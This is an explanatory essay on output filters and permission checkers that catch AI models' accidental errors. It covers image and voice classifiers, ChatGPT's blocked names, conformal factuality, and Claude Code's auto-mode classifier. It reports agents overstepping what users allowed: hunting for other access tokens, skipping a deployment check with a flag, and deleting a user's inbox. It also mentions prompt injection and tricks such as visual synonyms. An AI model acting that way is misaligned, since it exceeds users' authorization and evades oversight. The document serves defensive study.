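# Output-side filters as insurance against a model's own accidental errors

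## What is an output-side filter, and what errors is it meant to insure against?

An output-side filter checks what an AI system has produced, or is about to do, before anyone receives the output or the action takes effect. It is separate from the model's own decision to refuse. The filter is often itself a model that takes the output and returns a verdict or a score. Companies that sell image generators use such filters to block pictures that break their rules. Companies that sell agents (models that act through tools, for example by running commands or editing files) use them to stop a command before it runs.

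A *misuse filter* is meant to stop users from getting harmful help, while an *accident filter* is meant to catch the model's unintended mistakes on benign requests, where the user wants nothing harmful or forbidden. For example, an accident filter is useful to someone who asks for a picture of a picnic and would be embarrassed by a suggestive one. A misuse filter doesn't directly benefit that person and occasionally results in a refusal.

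### Where the filter sits

The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the safety document OpenAI published with the product, shows the usual order of the safety layers in an image generator. First, a language model compares the request with OpenAI's policies and can refuse it before it reaches the image model. A second model, the monitor, then checks all the text and images that go into the generator. The monitor also checks the finished picture, and if the picture breaks the policies, the user never sees it.

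An input check examines the request and has to predict how the model will respond. The model's own refusal can draw on the whole conversation, but it depends on the model detecting the mistake it is about to make. An output check examines the finished response.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports how many bad images an output filter catches after a prompt filter misses them. OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts written to elicit forbidden pictures, and an automated grader judged that 685 of them broke the policies. The prompt filter would have caught 529 of the 685, the image filter 598, and the two together 658. So only the image filter would have caught 129 of the bad images, because their prompts looked acceptable. The prompts were deliberate attacks, so these results are weak evidence about how often the filters would catch bad images for ordinary users. But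 ordinary users do write prompts that look acceptable, so a filter for accidental errors should check the output.

An action check sits between an agent and its tools. One meant to catch accidents is a *permission checker*, which decides whether a proposed action may run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. It is a classifier that receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and it removes tool results because they can contain hostile text. Without those results, if the user never named "job abc123", the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it. Google accepted a similar limitation in Chrome. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities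 in Chrome*, describes a separate model that approves or rejects each step of a browsing agent according to whether it serves the user's goal. That model receives only metadata about the proposed action, not the raw web page.

### Whose fault the harm is

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) sorts the risks of Operator, an agent that used a web browser on the user's behalf, by which party is at fault. The user may ask for a harmful task, the model may make a harmful mistake, or the website may be hostile. A hostile website uses prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a page and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. OpenAI kept model mistakes as a separate category of harm when it moved Operator to a newer model.

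In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) classify risks a little differently. They separate mistakes, where the AI system does not know that harm will follow, from misuse and from misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. They also include structural risks, which arise among many people and systems with no single one at fault. They list "shields that verify the safety of AI actions" among four remedies for mistakes, but otherwise leave mistakes out of the paper. They argue that ordinary safety engineering should make severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment.

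That judgment concerns catastrophes, but mistakes on everyday tasks were common when Operator was released. OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled expected uses, such as purchases and email management, and found 13 errors. A user could have undone eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe: an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date and a wrong food order. This result is from January 2025, and newer agents have long since surpassed that model.

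DeepMind's distinction between knowing and not knowing is hard to apply to an agent that deletes a file because the file was in its way. The agent knew what it was doing but misjudged what the user would accept. Anthropic lists four causes of dangerous agent actions and tunes its classifier to catch both this kind of overeagerness and honest mistakes. Both count as accidents here because the user didn't ask for anything wrong.

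A model's accidental errors include unwanted content, false statements and actions outside the *authorization scope*, which is what the user has allowed an agent to change. An early version of the image generator DALL·E 3 occasionally answered a request for a picnic scene with a suggestive picture, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). The Decoder's *Lloyd's insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies* reports that Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount that did not exist, and that the airline had to honor it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told the agent OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it deleted her inbox. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails. Yue could not stop the agent remotely and had to switch off her Mac, according to the accountancy body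 ICAEW.

A filter needs different information to detect each of these errors. It can detect a suggestive picture from the picture alone. An invented discount reads like a real one, so the filter needs the airline's fare rules to check it. Deleting email is normal for an email agent and was wrong here only because of Yue's instruction, so the filter needs to have that instruction too.

### What an adversary changes

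Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, use the checksum from computer networking to explain the difference between accident and attack. A sender computes a checksum, a short number derived from the message, and attaches it. The receiver recomputes the number and compares the two. If noise on the line has corrupted the message, they will almost certainly differ. But an attacker who alters the message can replace the checksum with one that matches. The sender needs cryptography to guard against this, with a secret key that the attacker lacks.

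Someone trying to misuse a model can rephrase a request until something passes, split it into harmless-looking parts, or invent a respectable purpose. A miss rate of 1% on a fixed set of test prompts is therefore little assurance against misuse, since a persistent person will look for what the filter misses and may tell others. The model's own mistakes aren't aimed at the filter's gaps, so a filter that misses one accident in ten this month should miss about one in ten next month, provided that the model and its users stay the same. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification for auditors, makes a related distinction between intentional attacks and unintentional failures, because threat modeling and quality assurance are different disciplines.

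The user's own words are also the best evidence of what the user allowed when the filter is meant to catch accidents, whereas in cases of misuse they may be a cover story. If the words are ambiguous, the system can ask, and the user will welcome or at least tolerate the question. Operator paused for confirmation before steps such as sending an email, and OpenAI estimates that these pauses cut the risk from model mistakes by about 90%. Asking for confirmation doesn't stop deliberate misuse, which is one reason misuse filters often include a safety margin by intentionally blocking some requests that are probably harmless.

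Prompt injection involves an adversary, but the user is innocent and would want the error caught. OpenAI puts hostile websites in a separate class, yet also describes prompt injections as the final category of model mistakes. In practice, one check can guard against both adversarial input and model mistakes, which is how Parker presents Chrome's confirmation prompts.

Other cases are hard because the request is ambiguous. Testers of early DALL·E 3 got forbidden images by using what OpenAI calls visual synonyms, harmless words that stand in for something prohibited, such as "red liquid" for blood. Someone who wants a picture of spilled cranberry juice might also type "red liquid", and an input check cannot tell the two users apart. An output filter can check whether the picture contains blood, but not whether the user or the model is to blame for it. When it blocks a bloody picture, the same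 software may therefore act as a misuse filter for one user and an accident filter for the other.

Vague requests also cause errors. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code repository). The agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, but the user may have meant only the copies on his own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. These are accidents because nobody wanted harm, though the vague wording contributed. Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat whatever the agent chose for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. That rule will sometimes block what the user wanted, and whether the block was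 right depends on what the user meant, which nobody wrote down.

### Counting the errors

A filter can go wrong by blocking something acceptable, a *false block*, or by letting something bad through, a *miss*. Engineers also call these a false positive and a false negative. *ShadowBench-MCP* (2026), a test of how agents route calls to outside tools, supplies a set of counts small enough to follow by hand. It covers 48 cases, of which 14 were bad routes. One defense, policy-constrained routing, flagged 21 cases for review. The other, consensus replay, flagged 8. Treating a flag as a block gives this table:

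| | Policy-constrained routing | Consensus replay |
|---|---|---|
| Bad routes blocked | 14 | 8 |
| Bad routes let through (misses) | 0 | 6 |
| Acceptable routes blocked (false blocks) | 7 | 0 |
| Acceptable routes let through | 27 | 34 |
| Miss rate | 0 of 14 (0%) | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| False-block rate | 7 of 34 (21%) | 0 of 34 (0%) |
| Precision | 14 of 21 (67%) | 8 of 8 (100%) |

The *miss rate* is the share of bad outputs that get through, and *recall* is one minus the miss rate. The *false-block rate* is the share of acceptable outputs that the filter blocks. *Precision* is the share of blocked outputs that were bad. Zero false blocks in only 34 acceptable cases is weak evidence of a low false-block rate, because a filter with a true rate of 8% would produce the same result about one time in seventeen.

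These two defenses are different methods, but many filters let an operator make the same tradeoff within one method. These filters score each output and block any that score above a *threshold*. Lowering the threshold blocks more bad outputs but also more acceptable ones.

Precision also depends on the *error rate*, which is how often the model produces something bad on benign requests before any filter acts. In the table, 14 of 48 cases (29%) are bad, a benchmark proportion that doesn't represent daily use. Suppose a model errs on 1% of its actions and policy-constrained routing performs as it did above. Out of 1,000 actions, it would block all 10 bad ones and about 204 of the 990 acceptable ones. Its precision would fall from 67% to about 5%, even though it blocks the same share of bad actions and the same share of acceptable ones as before.

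### Premium and cover

An accident filter can be thought of as insurance. The harm it prevents is the cover, and the premium is its false blocks, added delay and computing use, which users and operators bear whether or not anything was about to go wrong.

The comparison leads to a simple test. Let *e* be the error rate, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-block rate. Let *H* be the average harm that a bad action does, *C* the cost of a false block, and *K* the cost of running the check once, in money and waiting time. The filter is worth its premium when

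*e* × (1 − *m*) × *H* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *C* + *K*

If the error rate is 1%, *K* is negligible, and policy-constrained routing performs as shown in the table, the filter is worth using only if the average error does at least about twenty times as much damage as a false block. Losing an inbox easily does that much damage, but a slightly off-color picnic scene may not.

Developers can reduce the delay, computing and refusals that filters add. Anthropic lets file reads and edits inside the user's project skip the classifier, so routine work does not wait for it. For misuse filters, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a design that combines a small separate classifier with a probe that needs little computing. The design used a hundredth of the computing that the small classifier would need to check all traffic. At that setting, it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public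 collection of chats.

When a filter wrongly blocks an output, who is affected matters as much as how badly they are affected. A filter against accidental errors usually protects the same person who suffers its false blocks, so that person can judge whether the protection is worth it. With a misuse filter, harmless users suffer the false blocks while the people protected are potential victims elsewhere.

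Unlike an insurance policy, a filter pays nothing to a person harmed by an error it missed. *Prevention and Precaution*, a survey of the economics by Courbage, Peter and colleagues (2025), uses "self-protection" for spending that makes a loss less likely and "self-insurance" for spending that makes it less severe. By these definitions, a filter that stops an error outright is self-protection.

The Decoder reports that the startup Armilla developed an insurance policy for AI errors, sold through the Lloyd's market in London, that covers legal fees and compensation when a company's chatbot harms a customer. According to the technology site The Stack, the insurer has to agree that the chatbot has fallen below initial expectations, for instance because its error rate rose from 5% to 15%. If the rate stays at 5%, the company bears the losses itself, and a filter can help reduce them. A $5 million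 professional liability policy might cover only $25,000 in AI losses. The market has since grown, and *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage* (Araullo, 2026) describes a product that combines AI liability with cyber and technology cover. The Stack adds that some insurers want stronger safety standards for chatbots, especially those that act as agents, to make them easier to insure.

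## How do filters catch unintended images, voices and false statements?

A filter can detect a suggestive picture from the picture alone, but to catch an unintended voice it must compare the output with the voice the model should have used. False statements are harder to catch, and OpenAI dealt with one group of them by preventing ChatGPT from saying certain people's names.

### Suggestive pictures

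When OpenAI tested early versions of DALL·E 3 in 2023, some users got suggestive pictures on purpose and others got them by accident. OpenAI separated these cases by the intent behind the prompt, treating visual synonyms as attempts to get a forbidden picture and the picnic prompt as innocent. Another innocent prompt that occasionally went wrong described a woman called Sarah with a shocked expression, and another described two men chasing a woman. The problem affected pictures of both sexes, but OpenAI found it most noticeable with women and connected it to earlier research on how image models sexualize women and girls.

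OpenAI struggled to find enough natural examples of these accidents to test against. It took some prompts from an early user trial and had the language model GPT-4 write others that were innocent but likely to cause such accidents in the image model.

OpenAI built a classifier that checks every finished image for "racy" content, its word for nudity and sexual content. The first part of the classifier is CLIP, a network that OpenAI had earlier trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns each picture into a list of numbers describing its content, and a small second model uses those numbers to predict whether the picture is racy. OpenAI left CLIP unchanged and trained only the second model, but this still required many correctly labeled pictures.

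OpenAI first labeled each picture by its prompt, which a text filter had classed as safe or unsafe. This mislabeled harmless pictures that came from unsafe prompts. The reverse error is worse for a filter meant to catch accidents. If a picnic prompt produces a suggestive picture, the method labels that picture safe, and the classifier learns to let such mistakes through.

Checking every label by hand would have taken too long, so OpenAI used a commercial Microsoft service that gives each picture a confidence score for raciness. The service's yes-or-no labels were unreliable, so OpenAI ranked the pictures by score, checked an evenly spread sample of 1,024 by hand, and used the results to choose its own threshold for relabeling the rest.

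The classifier also tended to miss pictures in which only a small area was offensive. To make training examples of this kind, OpenAI gathered 100,000 racy and 100,000 harmless pictures and replaced 20% of the area of each harmless one with a racy picture. A classifier trained on these alone could have learned to flag any picture with a pasted patch, so OpenAI also made a matching set with harmless patches, so that only the content of the patch distinguished the two sets.

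For the last change, OpenAI had the classifier score three overlapping squares of each finished picture and keep the highest score. Previously, it had scored only a square from the center, which cuts off the ends of a wide or tall image. The table gives the results as each change was added to the ones before. The first two columns come from the same general test set, the third from pictures made during the early trial, and the last from 64 difficult racy pictures, many with only a small offensive area.

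| Version of the classifier | False-block rate, general set | Recall, general set | Recall, early trial | Difficult pictures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels taken from prompts | 22.3% | 88.9% | 73.5% | 1 of 64 |
| Better training settings | 16.9% | 87.6% | 83.0% | 7 of 64 |
| Labels corrected | 9.6% | 87.4% | 89.8% | 24 of 64 |
| More corrected data | 10.6% | 88.2% | 92.5% | 31 of 64 |
| Cut-and-paste pictures | 10.4% | 88.1% | 92.5% | 41 of 64 |
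| Three squares per picture | 10.4% | 88.1% | 93.9% | 50 of 64 |

Correcting the labels cut false blocks from 16.9% to 9.6% and helped the classifier catch more bad pictures from the trial. Moving the threshold can't do both, so the classifier must have become better at telling good pictures from bad ones. Adding the cut-and-paste pictures then helped it catch ten more of the difficult images without increasing false blocks. Checking three squares did not change the results on the general set, probably because those pictures were already square.

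A false-block rate of 10.4% would still be high for ordinary use. OpenAI used the general set mainly to measure false positives, so it may contain more borderline pictures than people normally request. But if the rate did apply, and one innocent request in a hundred produced a suggestive picture, the filter would pass the previous section's test only if a suggestive picture did about twelve times as much harm as the loss of an acceptable one. It might do that much harm if a teacher were showing the result to a class, but probably not if an adult were working alone.

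OpenAI made false blocks less disruptive by running the prompt again, with the classifier steering the image model away from whatever had triggered it. The launch version, which included this second attempt, produced suggestive or borderline images on 0.7% of a set of prompts chosen to provoke them. That figure covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how many errors the classifier caught by itself. The rate for everyday prompts was presumably lower. These results are from 2023, and OpenAI has since moved on to ChatGPT Images 2.5.

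Besides unrequested suggestive pictures, early DALL·E 3 sometimes drew public figures whom the user had not named. In a trial with more than 100,000 requests, about 3,500 images contained a public figure, whether or not the user had asked for one. OpenAI extended its list of blocked names, but this doesn't help when the prompt contains none of them, so it also added an output classifier that checked finished images for public figures.

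### The wrong voice

In 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation. During testing, it occasionally began speaking in a voice like the user's without being asked. In one instance described in The Decoder's *GPT-4o's unexpected party trick*, the model shouted "No!" and then continued in a voice similar to the user's.

A single neural network processes all the audio GPT-4o hears and produces. The model therefore predicts its next sound partly from the user's voice, which probably explains how it could start speaking in that voice by mistake. A filter that checks only a transcript would miss this error, because the words may be acceptable.

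OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes two measures against unintended voices. OpenAI trained the model on examples that used the correct voice, and it built a separate classifier that checks the audio as the model produces it. The classifier compares the voice in the output with the chosen preset voice, one of a few that OpenAI had recorded with actors. If the voices don't match, the system blocks the audio and ends the conversation.

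The voice filter has a simpler task than the picture classifier because it only has to detect departures from a known voice, not recognize every wrong one. The same check stops deliberate impersonation, such as a fraudster trying to make the model speak as someone else. No user is entitled to a voice outside the approved set, so the filter can block both misuse and accidents without distinguishing between them.

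OpenAI reports that the classifier caught every meaningful deviation in its internal tests. These included other preset voices, recordings of various people, and clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt. Measured over a conversation, the results were:

| Language | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Precision alone doesn't give the share of normal conversations that the filter interrupted. If the model imitated someone in half of the test conversations, the false-block rate would be about 4% in English and 5% in other languages. In real use, the model rarely imitates anyone. If it did so in one conversation out of a thousand, a filter with a 4% false-block rate would cut off about 40 normal conversations for each one that contained an imitation. OpenAI could hardly have sold a product that did this, so the true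 rate was presumably much lower, though precision on a test set can't confirm that it was.

OpenAI acknowledged that the filter disconnected more conversations than necessary when people weren't speaking English, and called this a product quality and usability issue. The one-point difference in precision seems too small to explain the extra disconnections. Perhaps real conversations in other languages varied more than the test recordings did. Each false block was disruptive because it ended the whole conversation instead of removing a sentence.

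### Forbidden names

In late November 2024, people on Reddit noticed that ChatGPT couldn't say "David Mayer". It would start an answer, then stop and show an error message. Users soon found other names with the same effect. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Programmers who used OpenAI's models directly rather than through ChatGPT had no trouble with any of the names, so the obstacle was a filter in ChatGPT and not something the model had learned. The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) likens it to an old-fashioned computer rule that deletes the answer and prints an error if the name appears.

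The first name OpenAI filtered was probably that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had said that he was found guilty in a bribery case involving Note Printing Australia, a company owned by the country's central bank. His lawyers said, as reported by Fortune (2023), that he had worked there and had alerted the authorities to the bribes. Hood threatened to sue for defamation and gave OpenAI 28 days to act. In April 2023, OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements.

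ChatGPT also invented a sexual harassment scandal about Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, and cited a Washington Post article that never existed. He did not sue, and he said OpenAI never contacted him. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) complains that the system first made a mistake about him and then cut him off, leaving him little recourse.

OpenAI explained the filter to Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, who wrote about it in the Berkman Klein Center's *2024-2025 Update* (2025). The company said that it blocked a tiny number of names, either after privacy requests or because the model kept inventing things about the person. The filter was a patch from early 2023 that had changed little since, and OpenAI planned to replace it with a more refined one. Zittrain had not asked for a block. OpenAI had apparently checked a few professors' names around 2023,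 and what the checker saw about him was bad enough to put him on the block list.

There were few alternatives to blocking a name, though it seems a crude way to prevent a false sentence. A search engine can remove a result about someone by deleting a link. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) explains that a language model instead stores information implicitly across its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which makes personal data hard to find and erase. In 2024 the privacy group noyb asked OpenAI to correct or erase a public figure's wrong date of birth. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the data and could only block it on certain prompts.

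The name block stopped every acceptable sentence that contained a listed name, a false-block rate of 100%. A user could not ask what Turley had published or where he taught. The filter did not reliably block false sentences about listed people either. Zittrain found that ChatGPT would write about him if it included his middle initial, so an invented story could get out the same way. He also saw it write part of his name before stopping. The list also had gaps, since the filter did not block the name of Mark Walters, a radio host who had sued OpenAI over an invented embezzlement claim.

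Anyone who shares a listed name has the same problem. Ars Technica gives the hypothetical example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list with a David Mayer on it. The filter matches only the letters of the name, so it can't distinguish the pupil from the person it was meant to protect. Few conversations mention any of these names, so the block would barely affect an average over all of ChatGPT's users. But it could make ChatGPT nearly useless for a person called Brian Hood who wanted help with his CV.

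ChatGPT's block on the name "David Mayer" turned out to be a poor example of a filter against invented claims. OpenAI told The New York Times that a tool had mistakenly flagged the name for privacy protection (*Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?*, 2024). The article describes a theater professor of that name who had suffered for years because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list once used it as an alias. OpenAI wouldn't say whether the alias was connected to the block, which it removed in early December 2024, after the story had spread.

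Hostile users could also set off false blocks on purpose, because the filter's trigger was fixed and publicly known. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid "David Mayer" in faint type inside a picture of a math problem. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture, and a user who hadn't seen the hidden name wouldn't have known why. Ars Technica points out that a website owner could add a blocked name to a page to stop ChatGPT from reading it.

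This filter mostly inconvenienced people other than those it protected. Hood's reputation was at stake, but users with legitimate questions got the error message. In that respect, the name block resembles a misuse filter more than the picnic classifier does, although nobody involved wanted anything harmful. Even some of the people it protected disliked it. Turley called it chilling to be falsely named and then "effectively erased", though Zittrain did not object to his own block.

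Turley's name was still blocked in April 2025, when the conservative advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2025) tried it several times and got the same refusal. OpenAI does not seem to have announced an end to the remaining blocks, but ChatGPT now searches the web when someone asks who a person is. Before that change, a Norwegian user, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked the chatbot about himself and read that he was a convicted murderer who had killed two of his sons. The story was false, but it included the correct number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. According to noyb, ChatGPT no longer produces this story.

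Web search improves on the block because it makes the error less likely while keeping the name usable. The false material may still be in the model, however. noyb maintains that European data protection law requires OpenAI to fix or delete it, and filed a complaint in Norway in March 2025. Ireland's data protection authority has since taken the lead, and noyb still listed the case as pending about twenty months after the filing.

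### Checking an answer against its sources

A more selective filter would let ChatGPT output the name "Brian Hood" and remove only the sentence about bribery. To do that, it has to compare the answer's claims with some record of the facts. The usual method is to split the answer into separate claims, find documents relevant to each, and check whether they support it. A company that runs a customer service chatbot can use its own rules as the documents. For a question about a public figure, the filter might use an encyclopedia or news reports.

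*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) defines support as entailment, so a claim passes if the reference material implies it. The reference can be as narrow as one correct answer or as broad as all the relevant Wikipedia pages. An expert or an automated fact checker can judge whether the implication holds, but an error in that judgment will make the filter wrong too.

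This definition treats claims that the sources don't mention the same as claims they contradict. When Mohri and Hashimoto labeled claims by hand, they sorted them into factual, subjective, unverifiable and false, and let only the first two pass. This rule is sensible for a well-documented person, but it causes difficulty for a private one like Holmen. If the filter had split ChatGPT's story into claims about his children, his home town and his murder conviction, and no public document mentioned any of them, it would have deleted the true details along with the false conviction. If it let unverifiable claims through instead, the conviction would also pass.

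Some false statements are easy to catch this way. ChatGPT attributed the scandal about Turley to a newspaper article, and a filter that looked for the article would not have found it. Others can pass because the source is wrong. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, told The Wall Street Journal about an online article that falsely quoted him on whether an AI avatar could replace a dead actor. The website was full of AI-generated text. A filter that checked the quotation against that article would approve it.

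### Deleting the doubtful claims

Often no suitable document exists to check against, or finding one would take too long. Mohri and Hashimoto's method, *conformal factuality*, needs reference material only while the developer sets up the filter. After that, it deletes the claims the model seems least sure of. It is based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past cases to choose a margin of error large enough to cover a stated share of new ones.

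The developer starts with some questions and the model's answers to them. A language model splits each answer into claims and scores each one, with higher scores for claims that are more likely to be true. People then label the claims as true or false. From these labels, the developer finds the lowest safe cutoff for each answer, which is just above the score of its highest-scoring false claim. If the filter deletes every claim below that cutoff, only true claims remain.

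One cutoff has to work for all future answers, so the developer chooses how often it may fail. Call the permitted failure rate α and the number of labeled answers *n*. The developer sorts the *n* safe cutoffs from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

*k* = (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.

When a user asks a new question, the filter splits the answer into claims and scores them in the same way, deletes those below the cutoff, and has a language model join the rest into readable text.

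Suppose a developer has nine labeled answers and wants at least 80% of future answers to contain no false claims, so α is 0.2. Two of the answers have no false claims and need no cutoff, so they rank lowest. For the other seven, the highest score of a false claim in each answer is 0.15, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.62 and 0.90. The formula gives *k* = 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth-lowest of the nine values is 0.62, so the cutoff goes just above 0.62.

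Now a user asks about a local museum, and the answer contains six claims:

| Claim | Score | True? | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum is in Leeds | 0.95 | Yes | Keeps it |
| It opened in 1911 | 0.80 | Yes | Keeps it |
| It has a collection of model ships | 0.70 | Yes | Keeps it |
| A shipowner founded it | 0.58 | Yes | Deletes it |
| It closed during the Second World War | 0.45 | Yes | Deletes it |
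| It owns 40,000 objects | 0.35 | No | Deletes it |

The filter removes the false claim and two of the five true ones, so its false-block rate on this answer is 40%. A cutoff just above 0.35 would have been enough here, but finding that cutoff requires the labels. Without them, the cutoff has to be strict enough for answers in which the model was more confident about its mistakes. If the developer asked for 90% instead of 80%, the cutoff would rise to just above 0.90, leaving only the claim that the museum is in Leeds.

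The guarantee follows from the order of the safe cutoffs. If the new question comes from the same source as the nine old ones, its safe cutoff is equally likely to fall into any of ten positions relative to the old values: below all of them, between any two neighbors, or above all of them. The filter fails only if the new value falls into one of the top two positions, above 0.62, which has a two in ten chance of happening. The guarantee holds even with poor scores, but the filter then has to delete more true claims.

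The argument requires the new questions to resemble the labeled ones. If users begin asking about more obscure subjects, or the developer replaces the model, the old cutoff may no longer achieve 80%. The 80% is also an average, so a filter could reach it by being right about nearly every famous person and wrong about half of the obscure ones. Higher targets require more labeled answers. Nine can't support a target above 90%, and a target of 99% takes at least 99.

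Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on answers from GPT-4. They used 50 questions from each of three collections: requests for biographies, questions people had typed into Google, and math problems. They labeled the claims themselves because they had found many errors in earlier labels by paid crowd workers. The best practical way to score a claim was to have GPT-4 answer the question five more times and count how many of those answers repeated the claim. An answer counted as correct only if none of its claims was false or unverifiable. The figures are approximate.

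| Questions | Correct answers before filtering | Correct answers after filtering | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25–30% | 80% | Half |
| Google questions | 78% | 93% | A quarter |
| Math problems | 75% | 90% | A tenth |

The method was most useful for biographies. About three in four contained something false or unverifiable before filtering, and one in five did afterward. The filter mostly shortened answers instead of removing them. In a biography of a Canadian journalist, for example, it removed his date and place of birth and his award nominations but kept his career, books and teaching.

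The trade-off seems worse on the Google questions. Only about 22% of the original answers contained an error, and even those must have included some true claims. Yet the filter deleted a quarter of all claims, so a good part of what it removed was probably true. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the reader will use the answer. Someone settling a bet may prefer the full version with its occasional mistake, while someone checking a drug dose would give up a lot of detail to avoid one.

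Deleting claims can also damage an answer whose parts depend on one another. One of the math problems asked for the sum of i⁵, i⁻²⁵ and i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. GPT-4 wrongly calculated the middle term as i instead of −i, so its answer was 3i instead of i. The filter kept the correct steps for the first and last terms, which left the user with true statements but no solution. *Conformal Factuality* judges each claim separately, and a follow-up, *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025), describes its scoring as "independent". This matters little for a biography, since a person's birthplace and profession don't depend on each other. But in a proof or a medical explanation, a true conclusion may make no sense after the filter has deleted its premise.

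A single setup can miss its target by more than the averages suggest. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 questions in half, set the cutoff on one half and tested it on the other. Averaged over a thousand splits, the share of correct answers closely matched the target, but it varied between splits with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. A company that labeled 25 answers and aimed for 80% could easily end up with 70% or 90%. More labels would narrow the range. The method also assumes that the final rewriting step neither adds nor drops a claim. GPT-4 did this rewriting and could introduce a new mistake after the check. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing users the list of claims that passed the check alongside the text.

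Counting repeated claims takes much more computation than scanning for a name, because the model has to produce five extra answers to every question and the filter has to compare them. It also works only if the model's inventions change from one attempt to the next, as a made-up birth date often does. OpenAI says the errors that led it to block names were persistent. If a model says in all six answers that an innocent man took bribes, the claim gets the highest possible score and the filter keeps it. The developer could prevent this by including such cases among the labeled answers, but the cutoff would then have to rise until hardly any claim survived. To catch a persistent error without removing nearly everything else, the filter needs a source that contradicts the model.

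## How do filters catch an agent's mistaken actions?

A permission checker has to compare an agent's action with what the user allowed. Often the only record of that is a short request typed in a hurry, which gives the checker less information than the news report a fact checker could use for a sentence about Brian Hood. The checker in Claude Code's auto mode is a good example of this difficulty because both Anthropic and outside researchers have tested it.

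In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model approves or blocks the agent's actions on the user's behalf. Auto mode launched on March 24, 2026, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Until then, Claude Code normally asked the user before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic worried that people who click "approve" so often stop reading what they approve. Users could turn off the prompts, which removed all protection, or run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that needs new settings for each new capability. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

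### What auto mode is meant to catch

Anthropic lists four causes of dangerous actions: overeagerness, where the agent does more than the user would approve; honest mistakes, such as assuming a shared resource is a test copy; prompt injection; and misalignment. Anthropic said at the launch that it did not see misalignment in practice. The checker blocks the action in all four cases, so it doesn't need to identify the cause.

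Two incidents from Anthropic's internal log are examples of overeagerness. In one, an agent got an authentication error and, instead of asking the user, searched environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens, which might have belonged to a different task. In the other, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with a flag that skipped the check. Both agents were trying to solve the user's problem, and a tired engineer might have done the same. To catch such mistakes, a filter has to recognize when a plausible next step goes beyond what the user allowed, because a filter that looks for hostile behavior would miss them.

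### From proposal to decision

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to clean up a pull request, a set of changes waiting for review. The agent proposes a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server.

Claude Code first applies any rules the user has written for particular commands. Auto mode keeps narrow rules, such as one that always allows the test suite. It suspends rules broad enough to permit almost anything, such as one that approves every Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. Next, Claude Code allows actions on a fixed allowlist, such as reading and searching files, and edits to files inside the project, which the user can review and undo through version control. A force-push is neither on the allowlist nor an edit to a project file, so it goes to the classifier.

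The classifier first does a quick check, in which it outputs a single yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it clears the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the same model receives the same input again and is instructed to reason carefully before deciding. Most actions pass the quick check, so the slower reasoning step adds little to the total computation.

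Both checks apply more than twenty rules that block actions such as destroying data or sending it elsewhere, weakening security, relying on things the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review. The rules make exceptions for harmless cases, such as installing software packages that the project already lists. The classifier also has to judge the real effect of an action. For example, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier examines what the script does.

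A clear request from the user can override most of these rules, but Anthropic tells the classifier that a general request isn't enough. Asking Claude to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, while asking it to "force-push this branch" does. The reasoning check should therefore block the example above.

Anthropic chose to show the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls partly because of tests with other inputs. When Anthropic added the agent's prose and the tool results, the classifier did worse on overeager actions, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read and the agent's framing influences the verdict. When Anthropic showed it only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest bad actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

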